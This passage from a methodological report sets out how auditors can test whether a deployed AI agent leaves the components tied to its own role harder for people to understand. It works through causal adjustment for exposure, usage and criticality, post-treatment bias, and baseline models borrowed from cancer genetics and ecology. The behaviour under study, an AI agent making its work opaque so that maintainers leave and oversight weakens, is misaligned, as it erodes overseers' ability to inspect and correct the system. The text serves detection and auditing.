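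This is less at odds with the rise in complexity than it seems, because many smells are small, like unused variables, and an agent can delete ten of those while nesting a function two levels deeper. The count also somewhat favours the assistants. A new smell counted against a commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed, but any smell that vanished counted as a fix, even if the commit had deleted the code around it.

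Some evidence also suggests that later agents cope well with the code earlier agents leave. In a paired experiment, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*) found little added difficulty in maintaining inherited code once it passed its earlier tests.

Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a larger comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, a registered report, meaning that they committed to the plan before they had results. They intend to have agents built on three different models fix problems that developers fixed before 2021 in mature open-source projects, then compare the technical debt, or extra future work, that each version creates. They expect the agents' debt to grow faster from release to release.

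Every agent fix will start from the developers' code, so no agent will have to build on its own earlier work. The researchers will add up the differences between the paired fixes to estimate a long-term trend, and they acknowledge that this treats the changes as independent. The study could produce a good estimate of a, the opacity that a single change adds, but it won't show whether a grows as a component becomes more tangled.

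### Why exposure goes with the role, and how to count it

Role components attract the agent's work for ordinary reasons. When the organisation moves to a new version of the model, the agent usually adjusts the prompts, the tool definitions and the code that reads its output, while the tax calculation needs no change. When the agent mishandles a task, the fix tends to go into the task script or a prompt. Some role components also exist only because of the agent, so no one else has ever worked on them.

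The obvious measure is the number of commits by the agent that touched each component. Liu and colleagues identified AI commits from four kinds of trace: account names, author email addresses, author names and lines in the commit message that credit a co-author. They checked a sample of 100, and all 99 that they could still verify were correct. This shows that other people's work is rarely misattributed to an assistant, but not how much AI work is missed when a developer pastes in code and commits it under their own name. Agent commits are much easier to identify when an organisation gives its agent a separate account.

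Configuration files are a poor substitute for usage data. As *Speed at the Cost of Quality* acknowledges, a Cursor configuration file in a repository shows that someone tried the tool, but not how much they used it or on which files.

Even an accurate count of commits is an imperfect measure of exposure, because commits vary in size and teams record them differently. One commit may correct a typo while another rewrites the component, and a team that merges every pull request as a single commit will record far fewer than a team that doesn't. A commit that simplifies a component adds to its exposure while lowering its opacity. The analyst should also record the number of lines changed and follow files through renames, since an old component can otherwise look new.

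### Usage

The special case for the old export is an example of Hyrum's law, the principle that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whether or not anyone promised it. Maintainers who want to change something must then either break a user's work or keep the old path and add a new one beside it. Keeping the old path is nearly always easier, so after a few years the component contains several ways of doing the same thing, some of which serve a single caller that nobody remembers.

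Studies of software libraries, collections of code that other programs call, show how this reliance spreads. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025) examines 3,061 programs that use C and C++ libraries. For most libraries the average program used less than 40% of the functions, yet five libraries had some program relying on every function. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) reports that fifty projects that depend on Apache HttpComponents Client, a library for making web requests, used 1,308 of its 2,923 functions between them, and 1,085 of those had only one user among the fifty. Removing any of the 1,085 would simplify the library slightly but break the project that uses it.

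These figures show that users depend on obscure parts of a library. The claim that the library became harder to understand as a result is still an inference.

Direct comparisons of usage with complexity point, if anything, the other way. Mens reports that Kitchenham and colleagues found that the number of modules a module calls was related to how often it changed, how often it failed and how complex developers thought it was. The number of modules that call it was related to none of these. Modules with many callers tend to be small and simple. Later work on class dependencies found that heavily reused classes changed more slowly than classes that call many others.

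Programmers reuse code that is easy to reuse, so a small function that formats dates gets hundreds of callers while a sprawling one gets none. Once a function has hundreds of callers, people hesitate to change it, which lowers its exposure.

Popularity among users makes little difference either. In the repositories that Orlanski and colleagues measured, average erosion was 0.33 for projects with fewer than 100 stars and 0.37 for those with at least 10,000, a small gap compared with the spread of about 0.2 within each group. But stars measure attention to a whole project rather than reliance on one component.

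An auditor should therefore not assume that heavy usage raises opacity, or that it lowers it. Suppose a real system reversed the invented billing system's averages, with heavily used components at 30 and lightly used ones at 70. With the same mix of components, the baseline for the role components would be 40, while the others would average 62. If the role components also averaged 62, a simple comparison would show no gap, even though they were 22 points above their baseline.

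Components that serve the agent's role tend to be heavily used, because organisations put agents where work from several teams meets. Once the task script works for one team, others start sending their requests through it. The correlation is loose, though, because the setting that holds the agent's login is part of the role but may have only one caller, while the date formatter has hundreds of callers and no connection with the role.

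For code, the usual measure is the number of other components that call or import a component, which standard tools can extract. This measure counts a caller that uses one function the same as a caller that uses fifty. It also misses connections that don't appear as calls, such as two scripts that share a file format. As a partial remedy, Mens describes searching the version history for components that tend to change together. Server logs record real traffic, but a month of logs will miss a job that runs each January. For runbooks, the analyst can count the people who opened the page, but this misses staff who follow the procedure from memory.

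### Criticality

A payment script that has failed expensively tends to accumulate safeguards. After a double refund, someone adds a check. After an outage at the payment provider, someone adds a fallback to a second provider, which runs once a year and which few people have ever seen working. An auditor asks for an approval step, and security reviewers split one set of permissions into four. Each safeguard is reasonable but gives a newcomer more to understand before changing the script.

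Critical components can also stay opaque because engineers are afraid to rewrite them. Suppose that tidying a component would save 20 hours of staff time and carry a 2% risk of an outage. If an outage would lose the equivalent of 10 hours, the expected loss is 0.2 hours and the tidying is worth doing. If the same code had a more critical role, where an outage would lose 5,000 hours, the expected loss would be 100 hours and a sensible engineer would leave the code alone.

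In the rough model, this lowers c. If a stays at 0.20 and c falls from 0.15 to 0.05, 300 changes add 45 points instead of 15. For a component with two changes, the difference is only 0.2 points. Exposure and criticality multiply each other's effects, and role components are often high on both. A baseline that only adds their separate contributions would predict too little opacity for these components, and the difference would wrongly appear as excess opacity.

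This argument rests on incentives, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on exposure. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that the most common issue AI assistants introduced was overly broad exception handling, where code catches every possible error instead of only the ones it expects, and they counted 41,374 cases. In one, Claude Code wrote a block for ArchiveBox, a web archiving tool, that discards any error raised while loading a file. Code like this keeps a program running but makes it harder to find out what went wrong. So assistants write a lot of defensive code, but the researchers did not compare critical files with unimportant ones.

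Criticality could also make components clearer. Organisations often require a second reviewer for payment code, test it more thoroughly and give it to their best engineers. Mens cites a study of Gnome projects in which core developers introduced less complexity than occasional contributors and removed more of it. If an organisation's core staff look after its critical components, those components could be the clearest in the system. This may no longer hold if an agent takes over the work that used to get such attention.

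Criticality and the role are correlated for two reasons. First, organisations that trust an agent give it credentials for important systems, and components that hold credentials tend to have permission checks. Second, the more work the agent does, the more disruption there is when the task script stops, so a role component can become critical without any change to its code.

To measure criticality, the analyst can ask the managers responsible for each process what an hour's outage would cost, before they see the opacity scores. Their answers will be rough but may be enough to group components. Incident records have two serious flaws, although they look more objective. A dangerous component with good protection may never have failed, so it looks harmless in the records. Total downtime also depends on how long repairs take, which depends on how hard the component is to understand, so a measure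 based on downtime, unlike cost per hour, includes some of the opacity that the test is meant to explain.

### How much a poor proxy matters

Every measure described above is a proxy for the real quantity, and small errors in a proxy distort the analysis more than one might expect. In the invented system, usage explains the whole 22-point gap between role components and the others. Suppose the log assigns a random 20% of components to the wrong usage group. The analyst predicts each role component's score from the other components in the same recorded group.

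Of the 360 other components, 72 are heavily used. The log correctly records about 58 of these as heavily used, but it also records about 58 lightly used components that way, so the group recorded as heavily used averages 50 instead of 70. The group recorded as lightly used averages about 32. The log places 26 of the 40 role components in the first group and 14 in the second, which gives a baseline of about 44. The role components average 60, so the analyst finds a false excess of 16 points. With only 5% of components in the wrong group, the false excess is still about 6 points.

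Shuffling labels within the recorded groups won't fix this, because the components in each group aren't truly alike. The best protection is to measure each confound with at least two proxies that have different weaknesses, and to check a sample by hand. The agent's own work can also influence some of these records, which affects whether the analyst should adjust for them.

| Confound | Proxy | Main errors |
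|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Commits by the agent | Treats a typo and a rewrite alike; misses work under a person's name; counts clean-up as exposure |
| Exposure | Lines the agent changed | Automatic reformatting inflates it; a one-line change can be the hardest to understand |
| Exposure | Actions in the agent's activity log | Includes runs that changed nothing; older logs may be gone |
| Usage | Number of calling components | Ignores how much each caller uses; misses shared formats and other hidden links |
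| Usage | Requests or runs per day | Misses rare jobs; one noisy caller can dominate the count |
| Usage | People who open a runbook | Misses staff who know it by heart; confusing pages may draw repeat visits |
| Criticality | Managers' estimate of the cost of an hour's outage | Rough; managers may overstate the importance of their own process |
| Criticality | Past incidents | Rare; good protection hides the danger; downtime partly measures opacity |
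| Criticality | Number of approvals a change needs | Often follows department rules instead of risk; approvals can themselves make a component harder to change |

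## Choosing which confounds to adjust for

An analyst adjusts for exposure, usage and criticality to remove the opacity that would have built up anyway. This can go wrong when the agent's own work has changed those quantities. Suppose the agent writes the task script so badly that the two people who used to help maintain it give up. The agent then makes every change, and the script's commit count climbs. An analyst who compares the script with other components that the agent changes constantly will find nothing unusual, because the script's opacity caused its high commit count.

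### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal diagram is a drawing in which an arrow from A to B means that A influences B. The test looks for an influence of role on opacity. Exposure can be related to the two in three ways:

```
Confounder    role  <---  exposure  --->  opacity
Mediator      role  --->  exposure  --->  opacity
Collider      role  --->  exposure  <---  opacity
```

A confounder is a common cause, so in the top line both arrows start at exposure. For example, the agent might have patched an import pipeline so often in its first months that managers built its permanent job around the pipeline, while the same patches tangled the code. Role and opacity would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing the pipeline with components that were patched as often removes this spurious excess of opacity around the role.

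A mediator is a step on the path from role to opacity. In the task script example above, the agent writes the script opaquely because of its role, so the other maintainers leave. The agent's workload there then grows, and its extra patches make the script even harder to understand. Adjusting for workload by comparing the script with equally busy components would remove part of the effect of role on opacity. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) advise against adjusting for mediators when estimating the total effect.

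A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it can create an association between them even when they are unrelated. In an invented example, 20 of 100 components are role components, and exactly half of the role components and half of the others are opaque. The agent maintains all the role components because they are its job, and all the opaque ones because nobody else wants them. The busy components, meaning those the agent maintains, are then the 20 role components, of which 10 are opaque, and 40 others, all opaque. An analyst who compares the busy role components with the other busy components would expect all 20 to be opaque but find only 10. The agent would seem to keep its own role unusually clear, and this false deficit could hide a moderate amount of directed opacity.

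The auditor could make the same mistake without adjusting for anything. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) explain in *Collider scope* that selecting cases for a study can amount to conditioning on a collider. If the auditor examined only the components that the agent maintains, the sample would be those same 60 and would give the same false result.

Usage, criticality and size can each take any of the three positions:

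| | Confounder: adjusting removes a false excess | Mediator: adjusting removes part of the effect | Collider: adjusting creates a false link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Five teams already relied on a module, so managers put the agent there; serving five teams had also made it complicated | The agent routes other components through its task script, and each new caller brings a special case | The agent's new code calls its own tools; staff also attach new features to opaque modules that they dare not split |
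| Criticality | Managers gave the agent the payment script because it mattered; it already had many safeguards | The agent retires the manual fallback, so failures cost more and people add safeguards | An outage costs more where the agent's work stops, and also where nobody can repair the code quickly |
| Size | Staff handed over a long, old module because they had no time for it; its length also made it hard to read | The agent pads the script with needless layers | Role components gain code for credentials and logging; opaque ones grow because people add code around lines they do not understand |

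A baseline can reasonably adjust for a component's length before deployment, but length at the time of the audit is a poor choice because adding code is one of the easiest ways to make a component opaque.

An auditor has to use the system's history to decide which column applies, because no statistical test on the scores alone can determine it. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, points out that such analyses generally cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator, because they do not establish which came first. The two are easily confused. In the software engineering dispute over class size, Tahir and colleagues note that earlier studies reporting a "confounding effect" of size had in fact tested for mediation.

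The warning against adjusting for effects of opacity has one exception. Suppose staff ask more questions about a component when it is opaque, and the component's role affects the number of questions only through opacity. Adjusting for the number of questions would distort the estimated size of any excess, but Cinelli and colleagues show that a test of whether the effect is zero would still be valid. The exception rarely applies to commits, callers or outage costs, because role usually also affects them directly.

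### Post-treatment bias

Post-treatment bias is the distortion that comes from adjusting for something the treatment has changed. Here the "treatment" is being a role component. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the bias with an imagined trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. A researcher compares students who took the class with students who didn't, but only includes those who have little interest in politics afterwards. Students who took the class and remained uninterested are the hardest to interest in politics, and come disproportionately from poorer families. The untreated group contains more students whose interest the class would have raised. The class can therefore seem to reduce voting even though it increases it.

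An auditor who compares only components with few commits at the end of the year could make the same mistake. Role components that needed little work despite their role are probably simpler than average in ways nobody measured.

Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 conditioned on post-treatment variables. In nine of those 35, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Avoiding it is harder with an agent than in an experiment, because an agent has no clear moment of treatment and keeps changing its surroundings for as long as it works there.

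The analyst can't simply leave out of the adjustment everything the role can affect, because the role also brings honest work, such as prompt changes after each model upgrade. If the analyst ignored exposure altogether, the test would count the clutter from that work as directed.

The auditor needs to compare the real deployment with an imagined one in which the same agent does the same job but has no tendency to leave role components harder to follow. Model upgrades would still bring work to those components, but opaque additions would not have driven the other maintainers away. The baseline should use the exposure each component would have had in that imagined deployment, written E⁰ below, which nobody can observe for the role components.

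Economists call this the problem of "bad controls". In *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) define a bad control as a variable that the treatment affects and that also matters to how the outcome would have developed without the treatment. Their example is occupation, in a study of how losing a job affects earnings. Workers in similar occupations make a fairer comparison, but losing a job can push people into worse occupations. Caetano and colleagues prove that adjusting for such a variable as it stands gives a biased estimate, and that dropping it generally does too. They instead aim to adjust for the occupation a worker would have had without losing the job, which corresponds to E⁰.

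### One set of components, two baselines

Another invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Twenty role components had low exposure before deployment, which counts only changes by staff because the agent had not yet changed anything. Among other components with equally low exposure before deployment, 10% are opaque at the time of the audit, so the auditor expects 20 × 0.10 = 2 opaque role components.

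After deployment, the agent makes opaque additions to the 20 components. Other maintainers stop working on them, the agent takes over their share of the work, and the components' exposure becomes high. Of the other components with high exposure at the time of the audit, 50% are opaque, so the expected number of opaque components among the 20 is 10, and the auditor finds 11.

| Exposure measured | Share opaque among similar components | Expected | Observed | Excess |
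|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 10% | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| At the audit | 50% | 10 | 11 | 1 |

If the components were independent, 11 or more would be opaque less than once in a million times at a rate of 10%, but about 41% of the time at a rate of 50%. The same components therefore give very strong evidence or almost none, depending on the rate. In this story 9 is the right answer, because the components would have stayed quiet if the agent had written plainly.

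The same numbers could also come from a different history. Suppose nobody leaves, but the company starts selling in eight new countries and managers ask the agent to add each country's tax rules to these 20 components. Exposure rises because of the new tax rules, and half of the components with that much work are opaque anyway, so the right answer is 1. The measure from before deployment still gives 9 because it leaves out the new work.

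The earlier measure goes wrong here because workload grew more at the role components than at others that started equally quiet. If work had grown equally at all of them, the share of opaque components in the comparison group would have risen too, and the baseline with it. Carried over from job loss to an audit, a condition that Caetano and colleagues give for relying on the earlier value reads:

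E⁰ ⫫ R | E_before, Z_other

E_before is exposure before deployment and Z_other is the remaining confounds. The condition means that, among components that started alike, knowing which ones are role components does not help predict how much work they would have received later without directed opacity. The expansion into eight countries breaks this condition. Caetano and colleagues show that adjusting for E_before is also enough if later exposure has no further effect on the outcome, but this is hard to believe for code, where a patch from last month can tangle a component as much as one from last year.

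Most real histories will be mixed. Suppose request records show that 12 of the 20 components became busy because of the new countries and the other 8 because maintainers left. The auditor can then apply the high-exposure rate to the 12 and the low-exposure rate to the 8:

12 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.10 = 6.8

The excess is 11 − 6.8 = 4.2 components. This is a rough estimate of what the baseline would be with E⁰, and it is only as reliable as the auditor's reasons for placing each component in its group.

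### Measuring confounds before deployment

*Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) repeats the usual advice for studies of change over time, which is to adjust only for things that do not change or that researchers measured before the treatment. An audit following this advice would use change counts, callers and estimated outage costs from the months before the agent started, because the agent cannot have influenced them unless a pilot project came first.

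Many role components, such as the agent's prompts, tool definitions and task script, have no such history because they did not exist before the agent did. For these, the analyst could use the workload predicted in the deployment plan, if a written plan exists. For older components, changes by staff are only a proxy for the work the agent would later do. VanderWeele says that adjusting for a proxy of a confounder usually reduces bias but is not certain to.

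Adjusting for a variable measured before deployment can also introduce bias. Suppose the analyst adjusts for the number of complaints logged about each component in the year before deployment. Managers who were keen on automation logged many complaints and also brought in the agent. Tangled code also led to many complaints, and it stayed tangled after deployment. The number of complaints is therefore a collider. Among components with the same number of complaints, those with keen managers will tend to have less tangled code, so the adjustment will make the components in the agent's role look too clear. Cinelli and colleagues call this pattern M-bias, after the shape of its causal diagram.

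VanderWeele recommends adjusting for whatever causes the treatment, the outcome or both. That would exclude the complaints, which cause neither role nor opacity, but include the age and complexity of the code before deployment. He makes an exception for anything that can affect the outcome only through the treatment. If the agent's licence covered only one cloud provider, hosting might determine which components became part of its role without otherwise affecting how clear they are. Adjusting for hosting could then magnify the bias from any unmeasured confounds.

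### Lagged values

A lagged value comes from the period just before the one under study. The analyst could compare the opacity added between July and September with exposure between April and June. In VanderWeele's example of exercise and heart disease, body weight and exercise affect each other, so weight can be both a confounder and a mediator. Measuring weight a year before exercise makes it more reasonable to treat weight as a confounder.

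For an agent, a lagged measure captures real growth in workload that a figure from before deployment would miss, but it protects only against feedback within the quarter. If the other maintainers left in March, exposure between April and June already includes the effect of their leaving. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* raises a similar difficulty with obesity, which reflects years of earlier habits no matter when researchers measure it. A running total of commits makes this problem worse, so the analyst should count only the commits within each quarter.

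Lagging also requires opacity scores at several dates. Version control can supply the old code, but old versions of runbooks or the agent's notes may no longer exist. Timed tasks on all 400 components of the billing system took about 320 hours for one date. Scoring the start and end of four consecutive quarters means five dates, or about 1,600 hours, so most organisations would have to settle for a code metric or a sample.

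### Work that people assigned

Commit counts include work the agent chose to do. The analyst can instead count the requests people made, such as adding Norwegian tax rules or changing a supplier's address format. The same approach works for usage, because version control shows who added each call to a component. Calls the agent added to its own task script can go in a separate column.

People's choices still depend partly on the agent's work, though. Staff may assign a job to the agent because nobody else can follow the component. An opaque script may also break more often and so draw more repair requests. The analyst should therefore count only requests with a cause outside the code, such as a new law, a new customer or a planned model upgrade. Someone who has not seen the opacity scores has to sort the requests, and some will be hard to classify. The agent may have recommended the work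 that a manager then requested.

A count of requests also doesn't measure their size, since supporting one new country could take a line of code or a month of changes. Despite these faults, outside requests are the most promising addition to the pre-deployment figures, because they capture much of the legitimate growth that those figures miss.

### Reporting both results

When the order of events is unclear, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* passes on the advice to report results both with and without the doubtful adjustment. For the 20 components, the auditor would report an excess of 9 using exposure before deployment and 1 using exposure at the audit. This gives a less definite answer, but readers can see that the conclusion depends on why the workload grew.

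The true excess may not lie between the two figures. If honest work at the role components had fallen after deployment, the baseline from the earlier measure would be too high, and both figures could be too low.

Similar estimates with and without adjustment for a variable are weaker reassurance than they look, because two different errors can happen to be about the same size. In a study of job loss by Caetano and colleagues, conventional regressions with and without occupation both put the loss of earnings at almost 10%, while the study's preferred method put it at about 7%. The example is imperfect, because two more modern estimators, one with occupation and one without, came within 3–4% of the preferred estimate. Most of the gap therefore probably came from the conventional regression rather than from the treatment of occupation.

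When the results disagree, the version history can help explain why. If the opaque additions came first, other maintainers then stopped committing, and the agent's workload rose only after that, later exposure is probably a mediator. If requests for new countries came first, most of the growth was probably legitimate. The order cannot prove that the opacity was directed, because code that became tangled by accident can also drive maintainers away.

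The analyst should choose the main measure of exposure in advance. A good default is to use exposure before deployment plus later requests from outside the code, and to report a second result using exposure at the time of the audit.

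## Building the baseline

After choosing a measure of exposure, an auditor uses it to predict how many role components would be opaque if role made no difference. The simplest baseline gives every component the same chance of being opaque, and the most detailed gives each component its own chance. More detailed baselines prevent more false alarms, but they need more data and can count directed opacity as expected, so the test misses it.

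A second invented system makes the differences easy to work out. Like the billing system, it has 400 components, but 60 of them are role components and exposure is the only confound. The auditor decided in advance to count a component as opaque if its timed change took more than three quarters of the two-hour limit. Exposure is the number of changes before deployment plus the number of later requests from outside the code. It averages 10 at the low level, 40 at the middle and 160 at the high.

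| Exposure | Components | Opaque | Share opaque | Role components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 20 | 10% | 5 |
| Middle | 120 | 30 | 25% | 15 |
| High | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 90 | 22.5% | 60 |

Two thirds of the role components have high exposure, compared with about 12% of the others.

### One overall rate

The simplest baseline applies the overall rate of 22.5% to the 60 role components, which gives 13.5. This amounts to shuffling the role labels over all 400 components, and it holds fixed only the number of role components and the number of opaque ones. The count of opaque role components then varies from shuffle to shuffle as follows:

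mean = n × K/N

variance = n × (K/N) × (1 − K/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

N is the number of components, K the number of opaque ones and n the number of role components. The last fraction is there because no component can receive two role labels. Here the variance is 8.9, so the standard deviation is 2.99.

Suppose the auditor finds 25 opaque role components, which is 11.5 more than expected, or 3.9 standard deviations. Because the calculation did not account for exposure, this excess is weaker evidence of directed opacity than it appears.

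### A rate per unit of exposure

One obvious fix is to count opaque components per change. The 400 components have had 19,600 changes in total, which gives about 4.6 opaque components per 1,000 changes. The role components have had 7,050 of those changes, so the baseline rises to 32.4 opaque components. Against that baseline, a count of 32 looks ordinary and 25 looks low.

This baseline is too high because it is calculated as if a component with 160 changes were 16 times as likely to be opaque as one with 10. In this system, the share of components that are opaque rises only from 10% to 50%. The same calculation can also make the baseline too low. If the three levels had averaged 20, 40 and 60 changes, with the same shares opaque, the baseline would have been 20.5, and a count of 25 would have looked somewhat high.

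Even where the effect of exposure is proportional, a constant rate leaves out everything else that differs between components. This omission caused many false alarms in cancer genetics. Most mutations in a tumour do not help it grow, so researchers look for genes with more mutations across many tumours than the background rate would produce. The usual methods calculated the expected number of mutations by multiplying an average rate for the type of cancer by the length of the gene, using length as the measure of exposure.

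Lawrence, Stojanov and colleagues (2013), in *Mutational heterogeneity in cancer and the search for new cancer genes*, applied these methods to 178 lung tumours, each paired with normal tissue from the same patient. The methods flagged 450 genes. Of these, 101 were genes for olfactory receptors, which detect smells and have no plausible part in lung cancer. The list also included the gene for titin, a muscle protein and the longest protein in the human body. The tests already allowed for gene length, so length alone could not explain its presence. Published studies had already linked titin to breast cancer and an olfactory receptor to a brain cancer.

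To find the cause, the researchers examined 3,083 tumours of 27 types. Mutation rates differed more than fivefold between regions of the genome. Much of the difference was explained by gene expression (how actively cells use a gene) and replication timing (how early a cell copies a stretch of DNA before it divides). The average mutation rate was about 2.9 times as high in the least active percentile as in the most active, and about 2.9 times as high in the latest-copied percentile as in the earliest. Cells make little use of olfactory receptor genes and copy them late, so these genes collect many mutations in any tumour.

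The researchers then let the background rate vary with both features, as well as with the patient and the type of mutation. The list shrank from 450 genes to 11. Ten already had known links to cancer, and the other, HLA-A, is an immune gene whose damage might plausibly benefit tumours.

The short list looks right, but there is no complete list of true cancer genes to check it against, and a method that flags very few genes will also miss some. *Whole Exome Sequencing Identifies Frequent Somatic Mutations in Cell-Cell Adhesion Genes* applied the same method, MutSigCV, to 198 lung tumours and found only six genes. It attributes this to the small number of mutations and to the correction for testing 18,862 genes at once, and then searches a narrower set of cancer-related genes for others. An audit avoids that correction by making a single comparison for all the role components together, but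 then it can't identify which components are responsible.

### Why more data make a wrong baseline worse

A larger study would have been more likely to flag the olfactory receptors. Lawrence and colleagues explain why with an imagined genome in which a quarter of genes mutate at 4 per megabase (a million letters of DNA), half at 8 and a quarter at 20. The average is 10 per megabase, so an analyst who assumes a constant rate of 10 has the average right but will still flag many of the genes in the fastest quarter.

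Take a gene of 1,500 letters that mutates at 20 per megabase. The constant rate predicts 0.015 mutations per tumour, but the true average is 0.03. For rare random events the standard deviation of a count is roughly the square root of its expected value, so the gap grows like this:

| Tumours | Mutations predicted | True average | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
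| 1,000 | 15 | 30 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 300 | 12.2 |

The gene does not drive cancer in any row. With ten times the tumours, the error in the baseline grows tenfold but the random variation grows only about threefold, so a small study would probably overlook this gene, while a large one would flag it with great confidence. The large study would be right that the gene mutates faster than 10 per megabase, but that doesn't show that the gene drives cancer.

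An organisation with 40,000 components needs a more accurate baseline than one with 400, because in a large audit, small errors in the baseline can produce a very small p-value even if opacity does not cluster around the agent's role.

### Separate rates by stratum

The auditor can instead use a separate rate for each level of exposure:

5 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.50 = 24.25

This corresponds to shuffling the role labels only within each stratum. It keeps the numbers of role components and opaque components fixed at each level of exposure, and it assumes nothing about how opacity grows from one level to the next. Adding the variances of the three strata gives a standard deviation of 2.83.

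| Baseline | Expected | Standard deviation | If 25 are opaque | If 32 are opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rate | 13.5 | 2.99 | 3.9 standard deviations above | 6.2 standard deviations above |
| Rate by stratum | 24.25 | 2.83 | 0.3 standard deviations above | 2.7 standard deviations above |

A count of 25 opaque components is alarming only when compared with the baseline from the overall rate, which it exceeds by 11.5. Of that excess, 10.75 arises because the role components are busier. A count of 32 is well above both this baseline and the one adjusted for exposure, so exposure alone does not explain it.

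As with tumours, the size of the sample affects the result. In a system of 4,000 components with the same proportions and no directed opacity, about 242 role components would be opaque, while the overall rate would predict 135. The gap would be 11 standard deviations, compared with 3.6 in the smaller system.

Stratifying removes only the differences between levels, so differences within a level can still cause a false alarm. Suppose 60% of components in the busier half of the high stratum are opaque, compared with 40% in the quieter half, and 30 of the stratum's 40 role components are in the busier half. The correct expectation is then 30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 22 opaque role components, but the stratum's overall rate of 50% gives 20, which leaves a false excess of two.

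Narrower strata would reduce this error, but each would soon have too few components. Three levels each of exposure, usage and criticality make 27 strata, with an average of 15 components and about two role components in each. Lawrence and colleagues had a similar problem because most genes had too few mutations to give a reliable background rate. They pooled each gene's data with those of genes with similar expression and replication timing, so the groups could differ from gene to gene.

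### A smooth curve in place of strata

Another genetic method, GOseq, replaces separate levels with a curve. *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* (Young, Wakefield and colleagues, 2010) introduced it for experiments that measure gene activity by counting fragments of RNA, the working copies a cell makes of its genes. At the same level of activity, a long gene yields more fragments than a short one, so a real change in its activity is easier to detect. Researchers check whether some category, such as genes that help cells divide, appears unusually often on the list of genes whose activity changed. The standard test treats every gene as equally likely to make the list, so categories with many long genes tend to look important.

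The problem has the same form as the audit. The genes on the list correspond to opaque components, the category to the agent's role, and gene length to exposure. GOseq works in three steps:

1. Mark each gene 1 if its activity changed detectably and 0 if it did not.
2. Fit a smooth curve that gives the probability of a 1 at each gene length. The curve may rise or stay level as length increases, but it may not fall.
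3. Draw a random set of genes of the same size as the real list, using the curve to weight each gene's chance, and count how many belong to the category. Repeat this many times and see how often the count is at least as high as the real one.

Young and colleagues tried it on prostate cancer cells treated with androgen, a male sex hormone. Allowing for gene length replaced 8 of the top 25 categories. The category of zinc-binding genes, which are fairly long, fell from 13th to 145th, and the category of genes involved in one stage of building proteins, which are very short, rose from 92nd to 8th.

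To test whether the new ranking was better, not just different, the researchers used liver and kidney samples that had also been measured with microarrays, an older technology without the length problem. GOseq's results matched the microarray results more often than the standard test's did, but this is fairly weak support (p = 0.067 for the difference). The stronger argument for the method is that the length problem follows directly from how the counting works.

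The third step needs care when an auditor copies it. If the auditor draws 90 components from the invented system with weights of 10, 25 and 50 for low, middle and high exposure, the draws contain about 22.5 role components on average, not 24.25, because the heavily weighted components start to run out during the draw. This matters little when the drawn set is a small part of the whole, but here it is almost a quarter. Shuffling role labels within strata avoids the problem.

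GOseq also has a faster version that gives every gene in a category the category's average weight. Young and colleagues recommend the slower random draws when the weights vary widely. The role components' weights vary fivefold, so an auditor should use random draws too.

Young and colleagues warn that GOseq removes any trend with gene length, including a real biological one. They consider a large biological trend unlikely, and advise always adjusting for length because its effect comes from the measuring technique. They are more cautious about adjusting for the total number of fragments, which also depends on how active a gene is, and say the choice depends on the researcher's question. When they adjusted for it, only one category remained in the top ten. An auditor faces the same difficulty in choosing between exposure before deployment and exposure at the audit.

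### A regression on all the confounds

A regression can handle several confounds at once and gives each component its own probability of being opaque. The usual form for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which works with odds, the probability of being opaque divided by the probability of not being opaque. In the invented system the odds are 1 to 9 at 10 changes, 1 to 3 at 40 and 1 to 1 at 160, so they triple whenever the number of changes quadruples. As a formula:

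ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.02 + 0.79 × ln(changes)

p is the probability that a component is opaque. A component with 80 changes gets a probability of 37%, between the 25% for the middle level and the 50% for the high one. The baseline is the sum of p over the role components. If every component had exactly the average number of changes for its level, the sum would be 24.25, the same as with strata.

Usage and criticality each add a term to the formula. The formula may also need a term for the product of exposure and criticality, because each can multiply the other's effect.

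*Gene characteristics predicting missense, nonsense and frameshift mutations in tumor samples* takes this approach to cancer. It predicts each gene's number of mutations from the gene's characteristics and looks for genes with more than predicted. Including the gene's number of silent mutations, which leave its protein unchanged, substantially improved the predictions. That number reflects how fast the gene mutates, but because silent mutations mostly don't benefit the tumour, it is little evidence of whether the gene drives cancer. An auditor would want a similar measure of ordinary clutter that directed opacity cannot affect. The closest is opacity before the agent's deployment, but it is available only for components that existed then.

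Ecologists have also begun to build baselines that account for where each species is likely to live. *Diatom Cooccurrence Shows Less Segregation than Predicted from Niche Modeling* compares real communities of diatoms, which are single-celled algae, with simulated ones, some of which account for each species' environmental preferences. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) list using such information, including habitat suitability, among the remaining challenges for null models.

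A regression holds the measured confounds fixed only if its formula has roughly the right shape. The constant rate per change amounted to a regression with the wrong shape, and it raised the baseline from 24.25 to 32.4. Before looking at the role components, the auditor should group the other components by predicted probability and compare each group's prediction with the number that are opaque. If the formula gives 50 components each about a 30% chance of being opaque, roughly 15 should be opaque. A formula that passes this check can still give a misleading baseline if a confound is missing or badly measured.

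### How a baseline can absorb the effect

Ecologists have argued for decades about the opposite error, in which a null model hides a real effect. In 1975 Jared Diamond described pairs of bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, that lived on neighbouring islands but never on the same one. He took this as evidence that competition kept the species apart.

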